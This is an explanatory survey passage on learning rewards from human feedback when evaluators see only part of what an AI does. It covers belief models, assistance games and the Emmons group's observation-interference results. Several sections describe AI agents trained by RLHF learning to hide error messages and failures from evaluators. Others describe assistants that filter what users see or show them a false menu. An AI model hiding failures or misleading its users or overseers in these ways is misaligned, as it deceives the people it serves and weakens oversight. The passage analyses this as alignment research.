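| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

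If n is the value of non-linear storytelling and m is the value of moral lessons, stories 2 and 4 give n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. Story 1 then gives rule-breaking a value of −2, and story 3 gives scariness a value of 1. The learner can predict that Alice would give 3 to a scary, non-linear story without a moral, although she has never read one.

Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. Suppose the learner has no rating for story 3 but knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. It can then infer from m = −1 that scariness is worth 1.

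In this example, a one-point error in a single rating can change what the learner concludes. If Alice rated story 2 at 2 instead of 1, the same equations would give values of −5, 0, −2 and 2, and the learner would conclude that she likes moral lessons and dislikes being scared. With more stories than features, such errors would partly average out. Lang and Forré assume exact feedback and leave a theory of approximate belief models to later work.

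They also assume that the evaluator gives numerical ratings, whereas comparisons determine ratings only up to an added constant. Adding 1 to all four of Alice's ratings changes none of her comparisons, but the feature values become −3, 1, 0 and 1, so moral lessons again look desirable. The constant is harmless if the feature strengths always add up to the same total, but these stories have totals of 2 and 5. In this example, comparing one of the stories with a story that had none of the four features would determine the constant.

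### A vulnerability that the evaluator misses

The belief model becomes more useful when the evaluator misjudges something. Lang and Forré consider programs with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four programs and doesn't believe any of them contains a vulnerability, but one of the valid programs does.

The ratings therefore contain no information about how much the evaluator minds vulnerabilities. The learner can work out the other three values, but the value of a vulnerability could be −100 or +100 without changing any of the ratings, so more ratings of the same four programs wouldn't help. A learner that happened to settle on a positive value would train a programming agent to add vulnerabilities.

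The learner can fix this with a rating of one more program. Suppose the evaluator misses the vulnerability in the first program and rates it 5, then notices a vulnerability in another valid program and rates that program −15. The evaluator believed that the two programs differed only in the vulnerability, so the vulnerability's value is −15 − 5 = −20. The learner can then correct the first program's rating from 5 to −15.

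Standard reward learning would treat the two programs as having the same features and attribute the difference between their ratings, 5 and −15, to noise. A least-squares fit would predict the average rating, −5, which implies that a vulnerability is worth −10. If evaluators missed nine vulnerabilities for each one they caught, the inferred value would be only −2. The belief-aware learner could still infer −20, provided it knew which vulnerabilities the evaluators had caught.

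Evaluators don't have to understand everything they see, but they must recognise each kind of problem the AI might cause at least some of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than flawless evaluation, and developers could help to meet it by including programs with obvious vulnerabilities among those being evaluated. The requirement would still not be met for a kind of flaw that no evaluator has ever noticed.

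### Belief models that cover the true one

Nobody has a complete list of the features that an evaluator cares about, so Lang and Forré require only a model that covers the true belief model. A model does this if, for every assignment of values to the true features, it has an assignment that produces the same returns and the same feedback. If a covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit the feedback give the correct return function, so the learner doesn't need to know the true belief model.

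For example, an evaluator may think of "vulnerabilities" as one category, while the learner's model lists database vulnerabilities and memory vulnerabilities separately. The learner's model can represent the evaluator's values by giving both kinds the same value. It must also represent the evaluator's beliefs, so if the evaluator missed a database vulnerability, it must be missing from the believed features in both models.

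The extra detail in a covering model can leave more ambiguity than the true model would. If evaluators have caught only database vulnerabilities, the learner's model can't determine the value of memory vulnerabilities, even though the evaluator regards the two as the same thing. Restricting the possible values can remove the extra ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a simulated hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid, while the evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the learner allows any reward for pressing, it could add 1 in one position and subtract 1 in its mirror image without affecting the feedback. Assuming that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation removes all the ambiguity.

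We can show that a model covers the true one by finding a linear ontology translation, which is a fixed set of weighted sums that turns the learner's features into the evaluator's. In the programming example, the translation adds the two kinds of vulnerability together. The same translation has to work for both the features that are actually present and those the evaluator believes are present. Nobody needs to write the translation down for the method to succeed, as long as one exists.

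### Building a belief model from a foundation model

This led Lang and Forré to suggest using foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots. A foundation model represents whatever it reads as a long list of internal numbers. Research on sparse autoencoders, which convert those numbers into features that people can interpret, suggests that a linear translation into human concepts may exist. Their proposal has four steps:

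1. Give the model what the evaluator saw, after adapting it to understand as much as the evaluator and no more.
2. Fit one weight for each internal number, so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's feedback.
3. Give the original model the complete trajectory, and apply the same weights to its internal numbers.
4. Train the AI to score well on the result.

If this works, the weights capture how much the evaluator minds a vulnerability when they notice one. The original model then detects vulnerabilities that the evaluator missed, which lowers the score. The original model must be able to recognise whatever matters to the evaluator, such as whether a difficult proof is correct.

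Lang and Forré call the adaptation in the first step the most speculative part, and offer three ways to do it. The easiest applies when the evaluator's only problem is missing information, as with the installation logs. The developer can then use the same model in both steps, but show it only the log while fitting the weights. This is almost ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is trained on what the evaluator saw and given the full record only afterwards. It would take little extra work to try. But the evaluator and the model can still make different guesses from the same log. If the evaluator thinks a silent NumPy installation has a 10% chance and the model's internal numbers reflect a 90% chance, the learned value of the installation will be about 0.6 instead of 5.

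When the evaluator sees the code but doesn't understand it, the developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator. This might change the model's answers without changing what it represents internally. Lang and Forré point to evidence that researchers can sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's internal numbers even when its output is false. If the model still represents a vulnerability while answering as though there were none, the fitted weights will associate the vulnerability with the evaluator's approval. Some evidence also supports the approach. One model that researchers trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments had internal numbers that also predicted people's brain activity.

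The last option is to use a version of the same model from earlier in its training. It might share the evaluator's blind spots because it is less capable, but a weaker model's blind spots may not resemble a person's. Its internal numbers would also have to represent the same things as the later version's, or the weights would not transfer between the two.

### How well the idea has held up so far

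Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical. They propose testing the method first on simulated people with known features and beliefs, so that researchers could calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether the method fails exactly where the theory predicts. They also suggest comparing it with standard RLHF while varying how much the evaluator can see. Experiments on related problems already suggest some of the obstacles.

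*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) tests a much simpler correction, with an AI model as the evaluator, on agents that operate a computer. Researchers estimate how often the evaluator fails a successful run and how often it passes a failed one, then adjust the agent's rewards to compensate. Suppose an evaluator passes 80% of successes and 10% of failures. If it passes 45% of an agent's runs, the agent must have succeeded half the time, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The study found that the correction made the rewards more accurate.

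This approach assumes that the evaluator's error rates stay roughly fixed, but an agent can change them during training. Suppose the agent learns to hide its failures, so that the evaluator passes 50% of them, while its success rate falls to 20%. The evaluator now passes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 56% of its runs, and the old correction gives an estimated success rate of 66%. A belief matrix avoids this mistake because it describes what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, regardless of how often that log appears. But it still assumes that the evaluator's beliefs about a given log stay the same over time.

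People's beliefs about an agent's abilities can affect their judgements even when they see everything. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy, for example, may prefer that it take the longer, safer path. In an experiment with human participants, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming changed both these beliefs and people's preferences. A belief model fitted before evaluators hear about a scandal involving hidden errors may therefore be wrong afterwards. The result also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to give evaluators accurate information about the agent before they judge it. The study didn't test whether this improves an AI trained from start to finish on human feedback.

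Evaluators also differ in how closely they look. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models an evaluator who has all the evidence but limited attention. The log of the odds that they choose the better option is

default tendency + attention × difference in value,

where attention varies from one comparison to the next. A near-even split can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. A difference of 0.2 with attention of 1 produces the same choices as a difference of 2 with attention of 0.1. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and default tendencies. The belief-aware learner of Lang and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming that it knows β and that β is the same for every comparison.

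Varying attention can reverse a ranking even when most people judge every pair correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and people compare B and C with attention of 0.5, A and B with 0.1, and A and C with 0.05. They then prefer A to each of the others about 52.5% of the time and B to C about 62% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, B wins more comparisons than A, so a standard reward model ranks B first.

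In one set of perceptual comparisons that Xing analysed, the sensitivity of people's choices to a real difference varied sixfold between evaluators, so a single belief model for a whole group could fit many of its members badly. Collecting more labels is an inefficient remedy, because detecting the same difference takes about a hundred times as many labels when evaluators are a tenth as attentive. Response times may help, since in the same data they carried information about the size of a difference that the choices alone did not.

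The assumption that features add up could also cause problems. A vulnerability in a bank's login page matters far more than the same vulnerability in an offline game, so "vulnerability" has no single value. A developer could add a separate feature for vulnerabilities in sensitive software, but evaluators would then have to catch some of those vulnerabilities too. Lang and Forré suggest studying non-linear models. They also assume that the reward model can read the complete trajectory. Where it can't, it has to rely on its own beliefs about the hidden part, which introduces errors like those Zolnouri and Cayci analyse.

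Training the AI can make errors in the belief model more harmful. The learner fits its weights to the evaluator's view of ordinary behaviour, then applies them to complete records of behaviour that training has pushed towards high scores. If the belief model wrongly assumes that evaluators would have noticed a certain flaw, the learner will treat their approval as evidence that they don't mind it, and the AI can score well by producing more of that flaw. Developers could look for such errors by fully inspecting a random sample of the trained AI's highest-scoring work and asking the evaluators what they had thought it contained.

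## Assistance games in which both sides hold private information

A belief model corrects a person's feedback after the fact. In an assistance game, the human and the AI act together, so either can also reduce the difference in what they see while they work. If a woman makes tea because the coffee has run out, the AI can look in the coffee tin, or she can leave the empty tin on the counter for the AI to see.

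### From hidden goals to a partly hidden world

In an early version of the model, only the person's goal is hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a person who picks a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The person and the assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the whole state of the world and all the person's actions, and must infer the goal from them. The person's policy is a fixed part of the environment and need not be a good one. The paper mentions a partly visible world as a possible extension.

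Modelling the human as a fixed policy leaves out people who change their behaviour because a helper is watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the human as a second player, who chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. In the paper's example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ.

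Suppose θ is 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that saw two staples would conclude that the human strongly prefers them and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

With the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that expected the human to be teaching it would infer only that θ was in this range, while one that expected the human to act as if alone would infer that θ was exactly 0.5.

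Both players in this game see the full state of the world. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) defined assistance games to allow for partial observability but, as Emmons and colleagues point out, did not study its consequences. Emmons and colleagues study them using the partially observable assistance game (POAG).

### The parts of the game

Write h and a for the actions of the human and the assistant, and x and y for what each of them observes. A POAG consists of:

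- a set of world states s, and a set of actions for each player;
- T(s′ | s, h, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after both have acted in state s;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, which describe what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, and it stays the same throughout the game;
- R(s, h, a; θ), the reward that both players receive;
- a set of possible observations for each player, and O(x, y | s′, h, a), the probability that the human observes x and the assistant observes y;
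- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and reward parameter;
- γ, the discount factor for later rewards.

A player's policy can depend on everything that player has observed and done so far, and the human's policy can also depend on θ. A policy is a best response if no other policy has a higher expected return when the other player's policy is held fixed. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected return.

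In the coffee example, the state is whether the tin is empty and θ is the woman's taste. She observes the tin, and the assistant doesn't unless it looks. Because O depends on the actions as well as the state, a player can act just to learn something or show the other player something.

### Inferring preferences from someone with their own view

Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant can treat the human as part of its environment, as Fern and colleagues did. The assistant's problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts on incomplete observations. The hidden state consists of the state of the world, the reward parameter, and everything the human has seen and done.

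The human's history has to be included because people respond to what they have seen, which may differ from the true state. Let b(θ, s, k) be the probability the assistant gives to a parameter θ, a state s and a human history k, and let π be the human's policy. After the assistant takes action a and observes y, its new probability for θ, a state s′ and a history extended by h and x is proportional to

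The calculation multiplies the belief b(θ, s, k), the human's policy π(h | k, θ), the transition probability T(s′ | s, h, a) and the observation probability O(x, y | s′, h, a), then sums the product over all states s.

The factor π(h | k, θ) contains every assumption about how people form beliefs and act on them, so the game doesn't remove the ambiguity between beliefs and values. An assistant with the wrong π for one of the umbrella carriers will still misjudge how much that person minds getting wet.

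Suppose the assistant has watched the woman make tea and now has to buy her a supply of her favourite drink. The right purchase is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. As before, 60% of people prefer coffee and the tin is empty 40% of the time, which leaves three possibilities.

| Her taste | What she saw in the tin | Probability before she chose | Probability after she made tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | 0.24 | 37.5% |
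| Tea | Nothing | 0.16 | 25% |
| Coffee | Nothing | 0.24 | 37.5% |

If the assistant buys without looking, it should buy tea, which is right 62.5% of the time. If it looks first, it finds coffee with probability 0.375 and knows that she prefers tea. Otherwise the tin is empty, her choice was forced, and the assistant should fall back on the 60% of people who prefer coffee. Its chance of buying the right drink is

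0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.75.

Looking in the tin is worth 0.125, so the assistant should look if the effort takes away less than that. The tin's contents alone are not evidence of her taste, because the tin is equally likely to be empty whatever she likes. They become useful evidence once she has acted, because the assistant can then see what she was responding to.

Asking her would raise the chance to 1 if she answers truthfully, but it might interrupt her. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and looking doesn't lower it, asking straight away is worth 0.9. Looking first and asking only if the tin is empty is worth 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.9, or about 0.94. A solution to the game includes plans like this one.

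### Why an optimal assistant turns the logging on

RLHF is the special case in which the human's only action is to pick one of two trajectories, and the AI estimates R from these choices. The payoff is still the true reward, so a policy that only looks better to the human doesn't increase it. Standard RLHF can perform poorly in this game. For example, Lang and colleagues showed that it can train an agent to hide error messages.

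Emmons and colleagues give an example with the opposite result. An assistant is installing CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off by default, and the installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can leave logging off, which shows the human nothing, or turn it on first, which shows the human a message reporting success or failure. The human then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, and not running it is worth 0.

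Without the log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the human does better by skipping it, which yields 0. With the log, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an expected payoff of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals a failure half the time.

The human needs to know whether the installation succeeded to decide whether to run the experiment. If it succeeds with probability p, running the experiment without the log has an expected payoff of 3p − 2, so the human should run it only if p is above two thirds. With the log, the expected payoff is p. Logging therefore helps at every p between 0 and 1, but the benefit shrinks to 2(1 − p) as success becomes nearly certain. If reading the log reduced the human's payoff by 0.1, the optimal assistant would turn logging on at p = 0.5 and leave it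 off at p = 0.98. Overjustification under RLHF, by contrast, could produce logs whose burden on the human outweighs their benefit.

This result concerns optimal play, and does not cover how to train an assistant that plays optimally. Optimal assistants also do not always reveal as much as they can. Training requires a measure of the true reward, and if developers use the human's approval as that measure, the assistant again has an incentive to hide failures. Experiments on assistance games avoid this problem by simulating people whose goals the researchers already know.

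### The cost of finding the best pair

Even the hidden-goal problem is hard to solve exactly. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. But the hard cases in their proof are unusual, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

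Finding an optimal pair for a POAG is NEXP-hard in general, which roughly means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. The source of the extra difficulty is easier to see with a hypothetical coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this coordinator to reduce their game to a POMDP. In their game, the human's only private information is θ, so the number of hidden states is just the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ.

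With ten possible values of θ and two human actions, the coordinator must still choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules for the human at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that reduces the complexity by an exponential factor without losing optimality. The method relies on the human having full information, so it does not apply directly to a POAG.

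In a POAG, private information accumulates. A human who privately receives one of two observations at each step has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, even if θ is known. A rule assigns an action to each history, so with two actions there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

If the human and the assistant shared all their private information, the game would become an ordinary POMDP. Solving it would be PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but probably much easier than solving the original game. Emmons and colleagues caution that communication takes people time and effort, and that the two sides may not understand each other.

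A second difficulty is that a game can have several optimal pairs. Suppose the woman can leave the coffee tin on the counter after making tea. She might leave it out to mean "buy more coffee" and put it away if she prefers tea, or do the reverse, leaving it out to mean "I'm finished with this". Either convention leads to the right purchase every time if the assistant shares it. If they follow different conventions, every purchase after a cup of tea is wrong, and the assistant would do better to ignore where she left the tin and be right 62.5% of the time.

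Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap between computing an optimal pair of policies and using it. An optimal pair is the best the two players could choose if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Developers can program the assistant's policy but not the human's.

### Building houses with an assistant

Until recently, experiments on assistance games had around ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, following a plan that only the human knows. Both get a reward of 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose 1 for each mistake either makes. Both can see the blocks already in place, so the plan is the only information the assistant lacks.

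The researchers trained assistants to respond to a fixed model of the human. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to compare courses of action. This design extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

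In 1,000 test games, the simulated human working alone used 200 block placements and removals to complete about 71% of a house. With an AssistanceZero assistant, the human used 158 and the pair completed 80%. The assistant built 27% of the house itself, compared with about 7% for the best variant of PPO.

These results depend on the model of the human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that assumed near-optimal play predicted real people's actions poorly and built houses much too quickly. Those that only imitated people predicted better but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. They chose a model that combined imitation with planning, based on recordings of 18 building sessions by five people. With this simulated human, AssistanceZero cut the number of human actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper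 cut it only to 241.

Real people then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar misplaced blocks.

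This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions and act on it before it is certain. The experiment didn't directly compare this approach with RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues judged hard to apply because single steps, such as moving left, are difficult to rate. It also didn't test a human who couldn't see the assistant's mistakes. The same paper comes closest to that case in a proposal for training coding assistants, where some of the tests that define success would be hidden from the user. The assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user never noticed, but developers would still need tests that captured what the user wanted.

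### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of good play. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove one for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human observes the current preference and acts. The assistant sees the human's action but not the preference, then acts, and both receive a reward that the assistant can see. Preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to the players' actions.

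The researchers measure success by "assistance regret", which compares the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Searching every pair is impractical because ten preferences and five actions for each player already give about 30 billion pairs. The researchers therefore aim for a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best total. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve many problems thought to be intractable.

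The general algorithms' total shortfall from this target grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the shortfall per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

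The human also has to follow an algorithm, which plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, so that the assistant has time to adjust. Few people would behave this way with a household robot, so the guarantee is more informative about what two cooperating programs could achieve. It also covers only private information held by the human. The quantity hidden from the assistant could be a fact about the world, such as whether the tin is empty, but the human always sees it.

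### Resolving the goal in one step

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games in which a single human action is enough to reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The goal might be shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person moves first, and the goal is again the only thing the robot doesn't know.

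Suppose that the robot initially gives shape A a probability b and assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants A always puts the next block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally happy to start with either position. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.2 this is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts with the top, the robot adds the side block and still completes B. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants A cannot get it.

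Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person considers how a robot would respond. Either block is a correct first move towards B, but someone who wants B would start with the top, because a block at the side might lead the robot to build A. A block at the side therefore signals A, and the robot's probability for A approaches 1 as the person's assumed rationality increases, whatever the value of b.

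When every goal has its own signal and no signal carries a penalty, this one round of reasoning gives an optimal pair for the whole game. The algorithm checks whether this condition holds. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, so it avoids the computationally heavy planning that a POMDP normally needs.

The robot can do worse if the person isn't signalling. With b = 0.2, a person who wants B and picks a first position at random will start at the side half the time, and the robot will wrongly build A. It builds the wrong shape in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of games, compared with 20% for the robot that always ends up building B. Lazarski and Fisac argue that their robot still gives people more control, and anyone who learns the convention can get either shape. Their test was a simulation, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn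 the convention.

The robot could also misread a person with a limited view. Someone who couldn't see that the top position was free might put the block at the side whichever shape they wanted. The robot would treat the move as a clear signal that they wanted A, although it showed only that they hadn't seen the free position.

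## When a helpful assistant would limit what the human sees

The optimal assistant in the CUDA example turns logging on, because the human can then avoid an experiment that would fail. But Emmons and colleagues prove that in some POAGs the best assistant hides information from the human, even though it shares the human's goals. They call it observation interference when the assistant takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world. The motive differs from that of deceptive inflation, because this assistant earns the true reward and gains nothing by looking better than it is.

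### Comparing two signals

For this definition, Emmons and colleagues take the meaning of "less information" from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce the first by adding noise to the second, without knowing the true state of the world, but could not produce the second from the first in the same way.

Suppose an indicator light shows whether a machine is working and is correct 90% of the time. If someone randomly reverses one in five of its reports, they will be correct 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A light that is right 74% of the time is therefore less informative than the first one, and no random reversal could make its reports right 90% of the time.

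Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes this as a matrix equation, PM = Q. Each row of P and Q lists the probabilities of the possible reports in one state, and M describes the added noise. For the two lights,

(0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9) × (0.8, 0.2; 0.2, 0.8) = (0.74, 0.26; 0.26, 0.74),

where a semicolon separates the rows. Such an M exists exactly when a person could do at least as well with P as with Q in every possible decision, whatever the stakes and whatever they believed beforehand. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the result to signals with infinitely many possible outcomes. Many pairs of signals have no ranking. If one light detects only overheating and another only power faults, neither can imitate the other.

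An assistant's action counts as interference if some other action would change the world in the same way and earn the same immediate reward, but would give the human a more informative signal whatever action she took. A robot that blocks the camera because it has no other way to reach a shelf is not interfering. The definition ignores what the human already knows, so hiding a version number that she read a minute ago would count as interference. Emmons and colleagues regard this as a minor flaw that doesn't affect their results.

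### Why hiding information seems pointless

A person who decides alone can't expect to lose by getting free information. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give the example of a bet that pays a dollar if a horse wins and loses a dollar if it doesn't. Someone who gives the horse a 50% chance expects to gain nothing by betting. Suppose they first get a free tip that is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the horse wins 70% of the time after a favorable tip and 30% after an unfavorable one. By betting only after a favorable tip, they gain 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 dollars on average. If the tip were worthless, they could ignore it and be no worse off.

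The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, although *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds an early version in a 1931 paper. Good's proof assumes that looking is free and doesn't change the facts the decision depends on. It also assumes the person updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the option with the highest expected value.

Information can hurt a person when an opponent also receives it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI whose advice is available both to a person it should help, the defender, and to an attacker. In one of their games, each player searches one of two places for treasure. If only one picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise both get 0.5. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender earns 0.75 on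 average. If it tells both, the defender earns 0.5, the same as with no advice. They also construct a game in which the AI can help the defender by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing everything.

A shared goal removes this reason for secrecy. *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1999) proves that less information never leads to a better equilibrium in games where a single outcome is best for every player, which include games with one shared reward. But this line of work covers games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. In a POAG, the assistant can change what the human sees before she acts, and she can learn something from the change itself.

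### Passing on what only the assistant knows

In the clearest example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA. There are ten versions, but only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible. It can remove any versions from the list before she sees it, and she then installs one. She and the assistant both get 1 if the version works and 0 otherwise.

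If the full list has six versions and two are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, she always succeeds. The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, and every one except showing the full list counts as interference. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant interferes. The user only has to choose something from the filtered list, without decoding anything or knowing that the assistant has filtered it.

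Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair involves no interference. Suppose an optimal assistant sometimes hides part of a log, and we replace it with one that shows the whole log. The human knows everything the assistant observed, so she can work out what it would have hidden, disregard that part, and act exactly as before. The pair therefore earns the same reward. With the CUDA list, she can't work out which versions to disregard, because that depends on facts only the assistant knows.

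A channel for messages also removes the need to interfere, because the assistant can show the full list and add that only two versions will work. The theorem assumes that messages are unlimited, free and perfectly understood. Real communication sometimes falls short of this, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant in practice. They note that assistants already search the web and return only summaries, and can process far more text than their users could read. A short note would still be enough for a list of ten versions.

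### Judging the whole policy

Removing incompatible versions from a list can give the user information if she knows how the assistant filters. She can infer that every remaining version is compatible, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. But she loses some information about availability, since a missing version may be either unavailable or incompatible. Neither list can therefore be produced from the other by adding noise.

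Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies instead of single actions. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world would give a more informative signal to a human who knew the policy. Filtering out incompatible versions counts as interference under the first definition but not under the second.

As another example, suppose a thermometer shows a random number below zero when it's cold and a random number above zero when it's warm. An assistant with a better idea of the temperature could replace each reading with its own estimate. This destroys the original readings, but a human who knows the assistant does this learns more about the temperature than they would from the original readings.

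The second definition can also count inaction as interference. Suppose an assistant knows that a door is locked. Trying the handle in front of the human would show her that it's locked without changing the door, so an assistant that doesn't try it withholds that information.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every POAG has an optimal pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the level of policies. Roughly, at each step they consider the policies that could still achieve the best result and select one that leaves the human least uncertain about the world. If a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the human could add the missing noise herself and earn the same reward. That policy would then also be optimal and leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the selection. This extends the result about a lone decision-maker to two players with a shared goal. But the theorem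 doesn't guarantee that real people could play their part in the optimal pair.

### Learning what someone wants from a false menu

The assistant may also alter what the human sees to learn her preferences. Emmons and colleagues describe a user who must choose between two machines in a computing cluster. Each is optimised for work on either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may be made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and only a little about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference, but must later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for another of her jobs.

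Suppose the two nodes available today are both CPU nodes, one from each brand. If the human sees the actual options and picks her favourite, the assistant learns which brand she prefers, which doesn't help with the later job. If the assistant makes one of the nodes look like a GPU node, it can learn what it needs to know from her choice.

In this example, getting the right brand today is worth 1 and getting the right kind of node later is worth 10. Suppose each preference is equally likely to go either way, the two are independent, and the false menu tells her nothing about the brands. The expected rewards are then:

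| What happens | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real menu, and she picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False menu, and she picks the kind of node she wants | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Real menu, and she tells the assistant what kind she wants | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With the false menu, she loses half a point today, because she gets her preferred brand only half the time, but gains 5 points later. This is interference even at the level of policies. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because another optimal pair avoids it. The two could agree in advance that, given two CPU nodes, she will pick the first if she generally wants GPUs and the second if she doesn't. This also earns 10.5, but she would have to ignore which of the two nodes she prefers, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

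Emmons and colleagues say that a human "acts naively" if she picks the option with the highest immediate reward whenever her choice has no other effect on the world. In every optimal pair for the cluster game, either the human doesn't act naively or the assistant interferes. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't change this, since only the human has the missing information. If both can send messages, every POAG has an optimal pair in which the human acts naively and the assistant never interferes.

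An assistant could usually ask users what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues reply that questions become a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make. In this example, asking is better than showing the false menu if answering lowers the user's utility by less than 0.5. One answer could also cover every later choice between GPU and CPU nodes. The case for false menus is therefore strongest when the assistant needs to learn many different preferences, each of which matters for only a few decisions.

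### Making a decision easier to get right

The third incentive comes from human error, and it can arise even when neither side has private information. For example, a user has to run a command with one of two flags, or settings. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. Either one would give a perfect decision-maker enough information to choose correctly.

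Emmons and colleagues assume that the user is Boltzmann-rational, so she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. After reading the summary, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7. With β = 1, she picks it 98.2% of the time, for an expected reward of

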